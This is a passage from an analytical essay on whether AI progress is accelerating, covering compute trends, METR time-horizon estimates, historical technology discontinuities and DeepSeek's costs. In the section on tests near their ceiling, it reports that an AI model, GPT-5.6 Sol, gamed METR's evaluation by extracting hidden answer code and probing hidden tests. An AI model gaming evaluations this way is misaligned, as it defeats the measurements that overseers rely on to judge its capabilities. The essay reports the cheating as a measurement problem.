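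A 21-point difference implies odds of about 35,000 to 1, but those odds assume that each model's deviation from the trend is independent, and models from the same period share chips and budgets. In cross-validation without the AlphaGo pair, adding the bend reduced the average squared error on held-out points only from 0.53 to 0.51. There probably was a slowdown, but accounting for it barely improved predictions of individual models' sizes.

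For the larger group of notable models, the simple exponential had the best BIC. An exponential with a bend had the best BIC in 42% of the bootstrap samples, and across all the samples the estimated growth after the bend ranged from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year. The implausibly high rates arise when the estimated bend falls near the end of the series, where a few models released within months of each other determine the slope.

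Epoch AI also tested whether Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023 and one of the largest models yet, might be a sign that the company was scaling up faster. Adding a break with a jump to the trend for the company's top models improved the BIC by 34 points but raised the cross-validation error from 1.37 to 1.50. Growth after the break was faster than the simple trend when the fit allowed a jump, but slower when it allowed only a change in slope. Epoch AI kept the simple exponential trend for these models.

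These estimates were reasonably accurate as forecasts. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 implies that the largest model in March 2023 would use between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out that month, is 2 × 10^25. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have given about 14 times that amount. Using only data from before GPT-3, a forecaster in 2020 would have needed a wide range, because those data supported growth rates from 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

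The measured growth rate still depends on the start date. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017 to May 2024, but Epoch AI thinks this was because language models started out small and caught up with the rest of the field by about 2020. After that, compute for the top ten language models grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's newest estimate for frontier language models is also fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. It shows no sign of another change in the growth rate since 2024.

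### Epoch AI's test of AI capabilities

Training compute is an input to AI progress, so AI could improve faster even if compute kept growing at its old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up on four measures of what models can do, including the time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

| Metric | Contents | Data for the first forecast end in | Evidence of acceleration |
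|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many tests combined into one scale | June 2024 | Strong |
| METR time horizon, in logarithms | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Strong |
| Combined Math Index | Several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | January 2025 | None |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric:

- a single straight line
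- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one break, chosen by BIC
- a line whose slope rises with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

Epoch AI then ran an expanding-window test, which repeatedly fits each curve to the data up to a certain date, predicts what comes next, and moves the date forward. Before comparing the curves, it had chosen prediction error over the following six months as the main score. Six months is long enough to count as forecasting, and a longer horizon would have left few forecasts to check.

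The number of model releases could also distort the result, because a company that releases small upgrades every month adds more points than one that releases a large upgrade once a year. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways: only record-setting models, only major numbered releases, the best score available each day, and daily values on straight lines between records. The main conclusions were the same each time. To see whether a few observations decided the ranking, it removed single observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily data, and checked whether another curve then ranked first.

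Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall on the three metrics with strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models, first released in September 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. Their line starts with a jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the line for other models. So the surprise was partly a level shift and partly a slope change, though the gain from reasoning could still be temporary.

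Several of the accelerating curves fit each metric nearly equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The choice of curve matters for long forecasts, because a hyperbola and a line with one bend may agree for six months and then diverge completely. In November 2026, Epoch AI still described the capabilities index's rise since September 2024 as linear, which is some evidence for a single bend over growth that keeps accelerating.

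A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the other metrics suggest. But the data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, which may be too short a period for a test to detect a bend.

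Epoch AI also cautions that the three accelerating metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can easily train models by trial and error. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. It also notes that companies began to use more of this training and more computing power per answer at about the same time as reasoning models appeared, so the word "reasoning" covers several changes.

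The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a separate line for publicly released reasoning models in June 2024, when none existed. The three positive results are not independent, because the metrics score many of the same models. Still, the study is much stronger evidence of a faster pace than a single record would be, because it uses more than three years of data and several metrics, and its main result holds when the data are prepared in different ways.

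### Three doubling times for one series

METR has published three doubling times for its time horizon, each with a different starting point for the series. In January 2026, METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and retested 14 models. The last two columns in the table are calculated from METR's results, starting from the 320-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

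| Data since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Projected horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

The 2019 row uses old scores for the earliest models because METR had not retested them. For the new tasks, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024. At most ten record-setting models contribute to the 89-day figure.

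Part of the difference in doubling times comes from a flat stretch in 2023 rather than steady acceleration. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes. A series that starts in 2024 leaves out that period of almost no progress and begins just as growth resumes.

A forecaster who picks a starting point because growth looks fast after it will usually overestimate the pace. Suppose transistor costs improve at a constant underlying rate of 0.50 log units a year, and someone divides 36 years of data into twelve three-year stretches. The fastest stretch will typically average 0.73 log units a year, 45% above the true rate. The same bias arises when software chooses the date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports, based on breakpoint fits, that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled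 about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the fit is more useful as a description of a few months of rapid growth than as a forecast.

Data that arrive after someone has proposed a start date are a fairer test. In March 2025, researchers suspected that growth in the time horizon had sped up in 2024. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 113 days. This is clearly faster than the long-run pace and somewhat slower than the 89-day figure. Both endpoints are noisy, but I think this rise is reasonable evidence that the pace increased.

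### Claude Opus 4.5 as a possible outlier

On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from just under 2 hours to 21 hours. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only days earlier. METR reported a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for that model and considered it on trend. At the long-run pace, the increase from that result to Claude Opus 4.5's should have taken more than five months.

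Critics doubted that the jump was real. Opus 4.5 had succeeded more often on tasks of 4 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, although METR's method assumes that success falls as tasks get longer. Opus 4.5's horizon at an 80% success rate had barely changed. Other benchmarks suggested a smaller lead, and METR's old task set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Defenders replied that most of the improvement came on the longest tasks, so it couldn't be the result of training on a few tasks of medium length.

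The results on the new set, which has 31 long tasks, partly support both sides. Opus 4.5's time horizon rose by 11% to 320 minutes, so its high score was not an accident of the old tasks. But the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, so much of the surprise came from underestimating GPT-5. Opus 4.5's lead shrank from 2.1-fold to 1.5-fold, and the doubling time implied by the two models rose from about 102 days to about 188, close to the long-run figure.

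### How the time horizon depends on the fitted curve

To calculate a horizon, METR gives a model tasks of known length and fits

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a skilled human, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had made these curves too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so a shallow curve has to reach 50% further out in order to match its results. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

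The same property means that, oddly, doing better on easy tasks can lower a model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR recalculated as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, because without those few failures the best-fitting curve was much steeper.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
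|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Success on every task under 15 minutes | about 9 hours |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The noise correction is uncertain, but the noise is a serious problem. Human testers had timed only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and METR's staff estimated the times for the rest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. The newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon and quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

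These errors affect the long-run slope much less than they affect how surprising the latest result looks. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. Lowering the last value by 40% removes about three-quarters of a doubling, so the doubling time between the two endpoints rises only to 97 days. But the same change sets the latest model back by two months of progress at the fast rate and nearly five at the long-run rate, which is often enough to determine whether the model looks early.

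### Tests near their ceiling

Every projection in the table of doubling times, from 19 to 93 hours, exceeds what METR can measure reliably. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added the warning when it included an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so one or two tasks can change the result substantially. METR therefore can't use its current tasks to tell which of the three doubling times was right for 2026.

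The next result was even harder to interpret because the model cheated. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. The model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer in one task, and used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests in others.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
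|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, which would take 1.1 years at one doubling every 89 days or 2.5 years at one every 196 days. Counting the attempts as failures puts GPT-5.6 Sol below Mythos Preview, while counting them as successes makes it one of the largest surprises in the series. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That is a sensible way to judge a model, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result can't also serve as a test of the trend.

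Other test sets are running out of difficult tasks too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and the larger number of high scores made the fitted curve less suitable.

Harder tasks would raise the ceiling but could also make the trend appear to bend. When METR last changed its tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, even though the models were the same. Testing old models on the new tasks would separate a real change in the trend from one caused by the tasks, but this isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

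## What followed earlier jumps in computing and other technologies

When a few years of data can't distinguish a one-off jump from a faster pace, a forecaster's conclusion depends largely on how likely she thought each was beforehand. She can base those prior probabilities on what happened after surprises in other fields. AI Impacts has collected many such cases, and computing has some well-documented ones too.

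### How often large jumps occur

AI Impacts started by collecting events that might have been sudden leaps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. The researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from other people, for which they offered a bounty in 2015. For each event, they chose metrics with usable data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

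Researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities, each worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Only 20 were robust, meaning that they clearly broke with a well-defined trend, and 14 of those were worth a century or more. These 14 made up 1.4% of the new data points in an average trend, and 12 of the 38 trends had at least one of them.

These frequencies are upper bounds for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain a discontinuity. People who suggest a trend for such a study usually have a famous leap in mind. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because some trends cover only a short period and may have had discontinuities outside it.

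A few kinds of metric also account for most of the discontinuities. Two measures of the size of Royal Navy warships supply 17 of the 88, and all 17 disappear if one assumes hyperbolic growth. AI Impacts classed 16 trends as product features, meaning useful characteristics that are not the main point of the product, such as a ship's size. Those trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that measured how well a product does its main job had only two discontinuities in total, neither of them large.

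Price-performance is closer to that last group, so its forecasters should expect fewer large jumps than the survey's average. A supercomputer's theoretical peak speed is more like a product feature. The survey also found no discontinuity in two measures of AI performance, error rates in image recognition and the playing strength of the best chess program. Grace describes the chess trend as so smooth that a point four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out.

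Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by going through the histories of about 50 technologies, from ceramics and roller coasters to radar, which he considered a random enough sample. He judged that 19 of them had plausibly had a discontinuity and that another 12 might have. Of the whole sample, he rated the discontinuity as big in 12 cases, or 24%.

Sempere's figure is far higher than 1.4%, but the two measure different things. Sempere asked whether each technology had ever had a big discontinuity, while the 1.4% is a share of data points. The comparable figure from AI Impacts is 12 trends out of 38, or 32%. Sempere's figure is almost as high, even though he did not choose his technologies for their discontinuities, which suggests that selection may not have inflated AI Impacts' result very much.

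Sempere's standard was looser, though, because he used his own judgement instead of measuring each jump against a trend. Several of his big discontinuities, such as the first aeroplane flight, took a technology from nothing to something. He also listed the transistor as a possible case because of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible. But in William Nordhaus's figures, computations per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

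AI Impacts counted only surprises of ten years or more, so neither figure measures how often the two- or three-year surprises more typical of computing occur. Its survey is more useful for learning what happened after a discontinuity.

### Jumps that began a faster pace

In several of the trends, a discontinuity came at the start of much faster progress.

| Metric | Event | Earlier pace | Later pace |
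|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | New ceramic material, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Flight airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | First jet-propelled vehicles | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flashes, 1943 | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year |
| Book production in Western Europe | Printing press | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years |

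Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a related material passed 90 kelvin the next year. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin, after rising by about 47 kelvin a year for two years. A forecaster who expected that pace to continue would have predicted a rate roughly eight times the 5.7 kelvin a year that AI Impacts calculated over a longer period.

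The faster pace in aviation lasted about twenty years. AI Impacts' series ends in 1976, and the record set that year stood for decades.

The same did not happen after other jumps. Shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern* on many measures. Grace adds that the ship never filled its holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable. Because the ship failed commercially, nobody had a reason to build a bigger one.

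The Egyptian pyramids are harder to classify. The record height for a structure had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres in about 2650 BC, and within about a century a series of five pyramids had raised the record to 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. A forecaster would have been right to expect faster growth when Djoser's pyramid was completed, but badly wrong to expect it a hundred years later.

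Grace found a relatively sharp change of pace in 15 of the survey's 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She concludes that a discontinuity greatly raises the chance of further fast progress, but calls this "a quick observation" that someone should check before relying on it.

Her figure shows how often a change of pace came with a discontinuity, but after a surprise, a forecaster needs to know how often a discontinuity comes with a change of pace. If each of the 14 trends where the two coincided had only one such discontinuity, then 14 of the 88 discontinuities, or 16%, came with a change of pace. Counting by trend, 14 of the 20 trends with any discontinuity, or 70%, had one that coincided with a change of pace.

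The difference matters a lot in the earlier example of a technology whose cost fell by 1.5 log units in a year. The forecaster gave a combined prior of 7% to a one-off jump and a faster pace. If she divides that 7% using the 16% figure, the probability of a faster pace after the surprise is about 13%, compared with about 64% using the 70% figure. Both calculations assume that all 14 changes of pace were accelerations.

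Part of the link between jumps and changes of pace also comes from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. Superconductor progress became 14 times as fast, so one year at the new pace brought as much progress as 14 years at the old one. An acceleration that sharp counts as a discontinuity within a year, even without a one-off jump. But if a metric with a new record every year started to improve 50% faster, each record would be only half a year early and none would count as a discontinuity. The survey therefore gives little information about the milder accelerations that computing forecasters usually have to detect.

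### Chip generations in the late 1990s

Chipmakers introduce new manufacturing technology in generations, or nodes, named after the size of the smallest feature they can make. Each node traditionally cut that size by about 30%, which halved the area of each transistor. From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years, according to Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021).

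The industry's official roadmap was based on chipmakers continuing to take three years per generation. They moved faster, according to a talk by Bill Spencer of SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). The smallest feature was 350 nanometres in 1995, and the roadmap scheduled 250 nanometres for 1998, but chipmakers reached it in 1997. The industry moved its roadmap forward that year and again in 1999, when it began using 180-nanometre technology. At the time of Spencer's talk, the roadmap showed the faster pace continuing until 2003 and then perhaps returning to three years per generation.

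In 1997 a forecaster could have read the early arrival as noise, a level shift or a slope change. The table gives the dates implied by each reading. The actual dates from 130 nanometres onwards are those Flamm lists for Intel's first products.

| Node | Noise: old schedule | Level shift: one year early | Slope change: two-year pace | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 | 1997 | 1997 |
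| 180 nm | 2001 | 2000 | 1999 | 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2003 | 2001 | 2002 |
| 90 nm | 2007 | 2006 | 2003 | 2004 |
| 45 nm | 2013 | 2012 | 2007 | 2008 |
| 22 nm | 2019 | 2018 | 2011 | 2012 |
| 14 nm | 2022 | 2021 | 2013 | 2014 |

After seventeen years, the slope-change forecast was off by one year and the level-shift forecast by seven. The single early node in 1997 did not justify much confidence in either forecast, but the next one in 1999 was strong evidence for the two-year pace. The faster pace then ended abruptly. At two years per generation, Intel's 10-nanometre chips were due in 2016, but Flamm reports that the company was projecting late 2019 at the earliest.

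Economists noticed that computer prices were falling faster before they knew how long this would last. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) found that prices fell by nearly 28% a year from 1995 to 1998. Computer hardware's contribution to US economic growth rose more than fivefold, to 0.46 percentage points a year. Jorgenson (2001), in *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, traced the faster price falls to the switch from three-year to two-year chip generations. He attributed about half of the surge in productivity growth since 1995 to the industries that produce information technology.

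Jorgenson thought it would be premature to extrapolate the acceleration indefinitely, because it depended on the two-year cycle continuing. He also said that no existing model of the chip market explained why the cycle had shortened. Spencer had no firm explanation either, but his sense was that a group of companies had discussed a two-year cycle and decided it was possible and therefore desirable.

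The two-year cycle continued for more than a decade after Jorgenson's warning, but many of its benefits shrank. Flamm measured Intel's desktop processors on standard tests. On integer tests, which cover work such as compiling programs and compressing video, performance grew by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% a year from late 2000 to 2004, and only 17% a year after 2005. Overall chip prices fell by 22.5% a year from 1975 to 1994, about twice as fast from 1994 to 2001, and then by about 28% a year until 2004. Changes in manufacturers' profit margins caused part of that speedup and slowdown.

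Costs show the same gap between the milestone and its effects. Flamm breaks the cost of a transistor into two parts:

cost per transistor = cost of processing each unit of wafer area × wafer area per transistor

If processing costs per unit of area stay constant and each new node halves the area of a transistor, the cost of a transistor falls by 21% a year when nodes arrive every three years and by 29% when they arrive every two. Intel's published figures for 2002 to 2014 imply a fall of only about 17% a year, slower than either rate, even though new nodes were arriving on time. For most of that period, Intel's area per transistor shrank by 38% per node instead of 50%, because the wiring between transistors had become more complex. Processing costs also rose, partly because chipmakers never made an expected move to larger wafers.

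Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) found that information technology still contributed significantly to US productivity growth after 2004, but less than it had from 1995 to 2004.

Economists disagree about how much the decline in chip prices slowed. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that the official US price index became misleading in the 2000s because Intel stopped cutting the list prices of older chips as new ones came out. The index tracked those list prices, so it recorded little decline while performance kept improving. Flamm agrees that statisticians need to adjust for quality, but he still finds a marked slowdown after adjusting. He attributes the one finding that prices kept falling at the same rate to chip characteristics missing from the statistical model.

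A 1997 forecast of two-year chip generations would have been right for seventeen years, but processor performance stopped growing at its late-1990s rate within about four.

### Clock speeds and the 10-gigahertz forecasts

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. In 1989 Intel forecast clock speeds of 150 megahertz in 1996 and 250 megahertz in 2000. The actual speed in 1996 was 200 megahertz, and the company raised its forecast for 2000 to 900 megahertz and forecast 4 gigahertz for 2006.

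By 2000 processors were ahead of that forecast too. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted that Intel's existing P6 design would reach about 1.3 gigahertz, close to nine times its speed at launch five years before. It predicted that NetBurst, the design of the new Pentium 4, would reach 8 to 10 gigahertz within another five years. Even 10 gigahertz required growth of 50% a year from 1.3 gigahertz, slightly less than the 55% of the previous five years, so the forecast was cautious relative to the recent trend.

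It was also based on Intel's own claims. Intel engineers later ran an experimental component at 10 gigahertz, when the fastest Pentium 4 on sale ran at 2.2 gigahertz. However, running a laboratory component at that speed is a very different milestone from producing a finished processor that does.

Higher clock speeds in denser chips produced more heat, and manufacturers could not remove it without expensive cooling. In February 2001, Intel's architecture chief, Pat Gelsinger, warned that chips would be as hot as the surface of the sun by 2015 if they stayed on their current design path (The Register, 2001). Clock speeds stalled in 2003 and 2004, according to Flamm. Intel then dropped its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium and announced that the line would stop at 3.8 gigahertz (CDRinfo, *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium*).

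The 1996 forecast of 4 gigahertz in 2006 was therefore almost exactly right, and every later upward revision made it less accurate. In 2000, actual speeds were ahead of the 1996 forecast. A forecaster who treated that lead as noise would have kept the 4 gigahertz figure, one who treated it as a level shift would have raised the figure to about 5.8, and one who extrapolated the faster recent pace would have expected 10 gigahertz in 2005. The 1996 forecast was partly lucky, since it assumed growth of about 46% a year until 2000 and 28% a year after that, but actual speeds grew faster at first and then stopped growing.

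In early 2005 the failure did not yet look unusual. At 50% growth a year, 3.8 gigahertz was about 2.4 years behind a forecast of 10 gigahertz, roughly an ordinary five-year forecast error for DRAM. The error became extreme because clock speeds then stagnated. In 2015 a reader commenting on AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, a page of the same article, wrote that a 5-gigahertz AMD chip had come closest to 10. The commenter had overlooked some fast IBM machines, but the fastest one Flamm lists, from 2012, ran at only 5.5 gigahertz.

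Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores speed up only work that can run in parallel. If a tenth of a program's work has to run in sequence, four cores make it 3.1 times as fast and sixteen cores make it 6.4 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, no number of cores can make it ten times as fast.

Whether computing slowed in 2005 depends on the metric. Coyle and Hampton found that performance on single tasks improved more slowly after about 2005. Total throughput, the number of tasks a machine completes in a given time, kept improving at about the old rate until around 2015. A forecaster who tracked throughput would have missed the end of the clock-speed trend.

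### From a petaflop to an exaflop

The fastest supercomputer reached a teraflop in 1997, according to IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier*, and IBM's Roadrunner reached 1.026 petaflops on 25 May 2008. That is a thousandfold increase in 11 years, or 87% a year. Roadrunner was not a surprise, because the trend from 2002 to 2006 pointed to a first petaflop at the end of 2008.

Another thousandfold increase at the same pace would have produced an exaflop machine in 2019. Forecasts at the time were similar. HPCwire (2008) reported that the most aggressive forecasts were for the mid-2010s and that extrapolating the TOP500 list gave the end of that decade. The article called 2018 "ambitious but not unrealistic" if research funding started within a year and a half. Representative estimates were that the machine would use around 120 megawatts, and it would need at least 100 million processor cores.

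In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass an exaflop, with a Linpack score of 1.102 exaflops. The step from petaflop to exaflop took 14 years, with growth averaging 65% a year, whereas the step from teraflop to petaflop had taken 11.

A three-year miss on an 11-year forecast is unremarkable in itself. For DRAM, the standard error of a ten-year cost forecast is three to four years of progress, though the error may differ for supercomputer records. The last-place machine on the list provides better evidence of a slowdown. After 2008, the year Roadrunner set its record, growth in that machine's speed dropped to 55% a year.

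The slowdown took several years to show at the top of the list. When RIKEN's K computer took the record in 2011, it reached 8.162 petaflops, slightly more than the roughly 7 petaflops implied by the old pace of 87% a year. But from the K computer to Frontier, the record grew by only 56% a year, almost exactly the rate at the bottom of the list after 2008. Governments can keep a record on schedule for a while by paying for larger machines. The last-place machine depends less on a few very large budgets, and it gave a better forecast of when a machine would reach an exaflop.

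### How much weight the computing cases can bear

Only two of these three histories began with a surprise. Early chip generations led to a lasting acceleration, while clock speeds rose faster than expected for a few years and then stopped rising. If these two cases are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of surprises that lead to lasting acceleration runs from about 1% to 99%, so they are almost useless for setting a prior.

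These cases are not a random sample. Economists studied the chip generations because productivity had surged, and people remember the 10-gigahertz forecasts because they failed so badly. Few people would have written about a processor that came out a year early and had no further consequences. All three cases also depended on shrinking transistors and ran into limits on power and heat, so a forecaster should not count them as independent observations.

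A single case can still refute a general rule. With chip generations, an early milestone marked the start of a long acceleration, so a forecaster can't dismiss every surprise as noise. With clock speeds, several years of faster progress ended almost at once, in a mature industry with detailed plans. With supercomputers, a milestone arrived on time just as the trend behind it was weakening.

The cases also suggest roughly how long a well-established acceleration may last. New chip generations came every two years for about seventeen years, more than a decade longer than assumed in the roadmap. Airspeed records rose quickly for about twenty years, and light intensity for at least sixty-five. Brief accelerations are easier to miss, so these periods are probably longer than average.

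## What the cause of a surprise says about future progress

Past cases are too few to show whether a new surprise will last, but a forecaster usually knows something about its cause. The same record can come from spending ten times as much as anyone expected or from finding a method that is ten times cheaper, and these have different implications for progress in the following years.

### Spending and performance per dollar

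The first step is to separate what a record cost from how efficiently its makers used the money:

performance = spending × performance per dollar

The two parts of the surprise add up on a logarithmic scale. If a machine is eight times as fast as expected but cost four times as much, two-thirds of the surprise came from the budget.

Most of the growth in frontier training compute comes from spending, which rises about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $52 billion in five years and $28 trillion in ten, which is close to the annual output of the United States. If budgets stop growing before then, training compute will grow only as computation gets cheaper, and its doubling time will rise from 5 months to 25.

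A surprise that comes from extra spending is even harder to repeat. A company that spends ten times the expected budget on one run gets about 1.4 years ahead of a trend of fivefold annual growth. To beat the trend by another factor of ten each year, it would have to multiply its spending by 35 annually. A $100 million run would become a $3.5 billion run the next year, then $123 billion, then $4.3 trillion.

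Companies also have reserves they can use only once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments. Such a company could make one run up to ten times larger by pausing its experiments, without buying more chips.

AlphaGo Zero's training run, which later runs had barely passed three years on, was a surprise of this kind.

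### Five causes and their usual effects

| Cause | Usual effect | Later observation that would support this reading |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | Noise, or a level shift if budgets stay high | Performance per dollar stays on its old trend |
| Specialised design | Level shift | Later specialised chips improve no faster than ordinary ones |
| New technique | Level shift, often spread over several years | Gains shrink once the technique is in full use |
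| New physical principle | Slope change lasting years | Several groups soon improve on the first result |
| Feedback | Slope change | Progress speeds up while staff and computing power grow at their old rates |

Specialised design, as in MDGRAPE-3, gains speed by removing waste, so the amount of waste limits the gain. If a program keeps half of a chip's arithmetic units busy, better programming can at most double its speed. The gain from shorter numbers is also limited, because going from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4 roughly doubles a chip's speed each time, but few halvings remain.

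A new physical principle can raise the limit, as the ceramic superconductors of the 1980s did, and give engineers many easy improvements to make. But it doesn't guarantee a faster pace, as with the MOSFET. The second and third improvements on a first result are better evidence of a faster pace than the first result is.

New techniques and feedback are the hardest causes to judge, and both are at issue in recent AI progress.

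### DeepSeek and the trend of falling training costs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a language model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, in January 2025. The V3 technical report estimated the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chips at $2 an hour. American AI companies were spending billions. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Many investors apparently concluded that AI developers would need far fewer chips.

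The $5.6 million covered only the final training run and explicitly excluded DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that final runs account for about as small a share of research computing at Chinese companies as at OpenAI. If DeepSeek's share was also 10%, its research computing for V3 cost about $56 million, excluding salaries.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was close to the existing trend. He said Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before V3, for a few tens of millions of dollars. The cost of reaching a given level of capability had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the time of V3. He judged that V3 was worse than Sonnet, which accounted for about another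 factor of two, so V3 should have cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

If Sonnet cost $30 million, one reading of "a few tens of millions", V3 cost 5.4 times less, which puts it about three months behind the trend. Without the allowance for V3's lower quality, the expected reduction is fourfold, which puts V3 about three months ahead. Neither gap is large enough to justify changing a forecast.

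Amodei had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he used the same essay to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Readers can't check the cost he gives for Sonnet, and the factor of two for quality is his own judgement.

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with OpenAI's GPT-4 avoids relying on Amodei's figures. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, a sixth as many as GPT-4 needed, and released it 21 months after GPT-4. That is a 2.8-fold improvement in training efficiency per year, and somewhat more after allowing for V3's better test results. Published estimates of the usual rate run from 3-fold a year for pretraining to 10-fold for the whole training process. This supports Amodei's main claim, though a modest jump could go unnoticed within such a wide range.

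DeepSeek's engineers found real savings, partly by training in 8-bit arithmetic. But a trend of falling costs already consists of such savings, so one more of the usual size does not change the forecast. The bigger surprise, as Amodei acknowledged, was that a Chinese company had delivered the expected reduction first. That was a reason to revise forecasts of who could build strong models much more than forecasts of how quickly costs would fall. Frontier training compute kept growing at its old pace afterwards, and Nvidia's market value passed $4 trillion in July 2025.

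### Whether the gain from reasoning models is temporary

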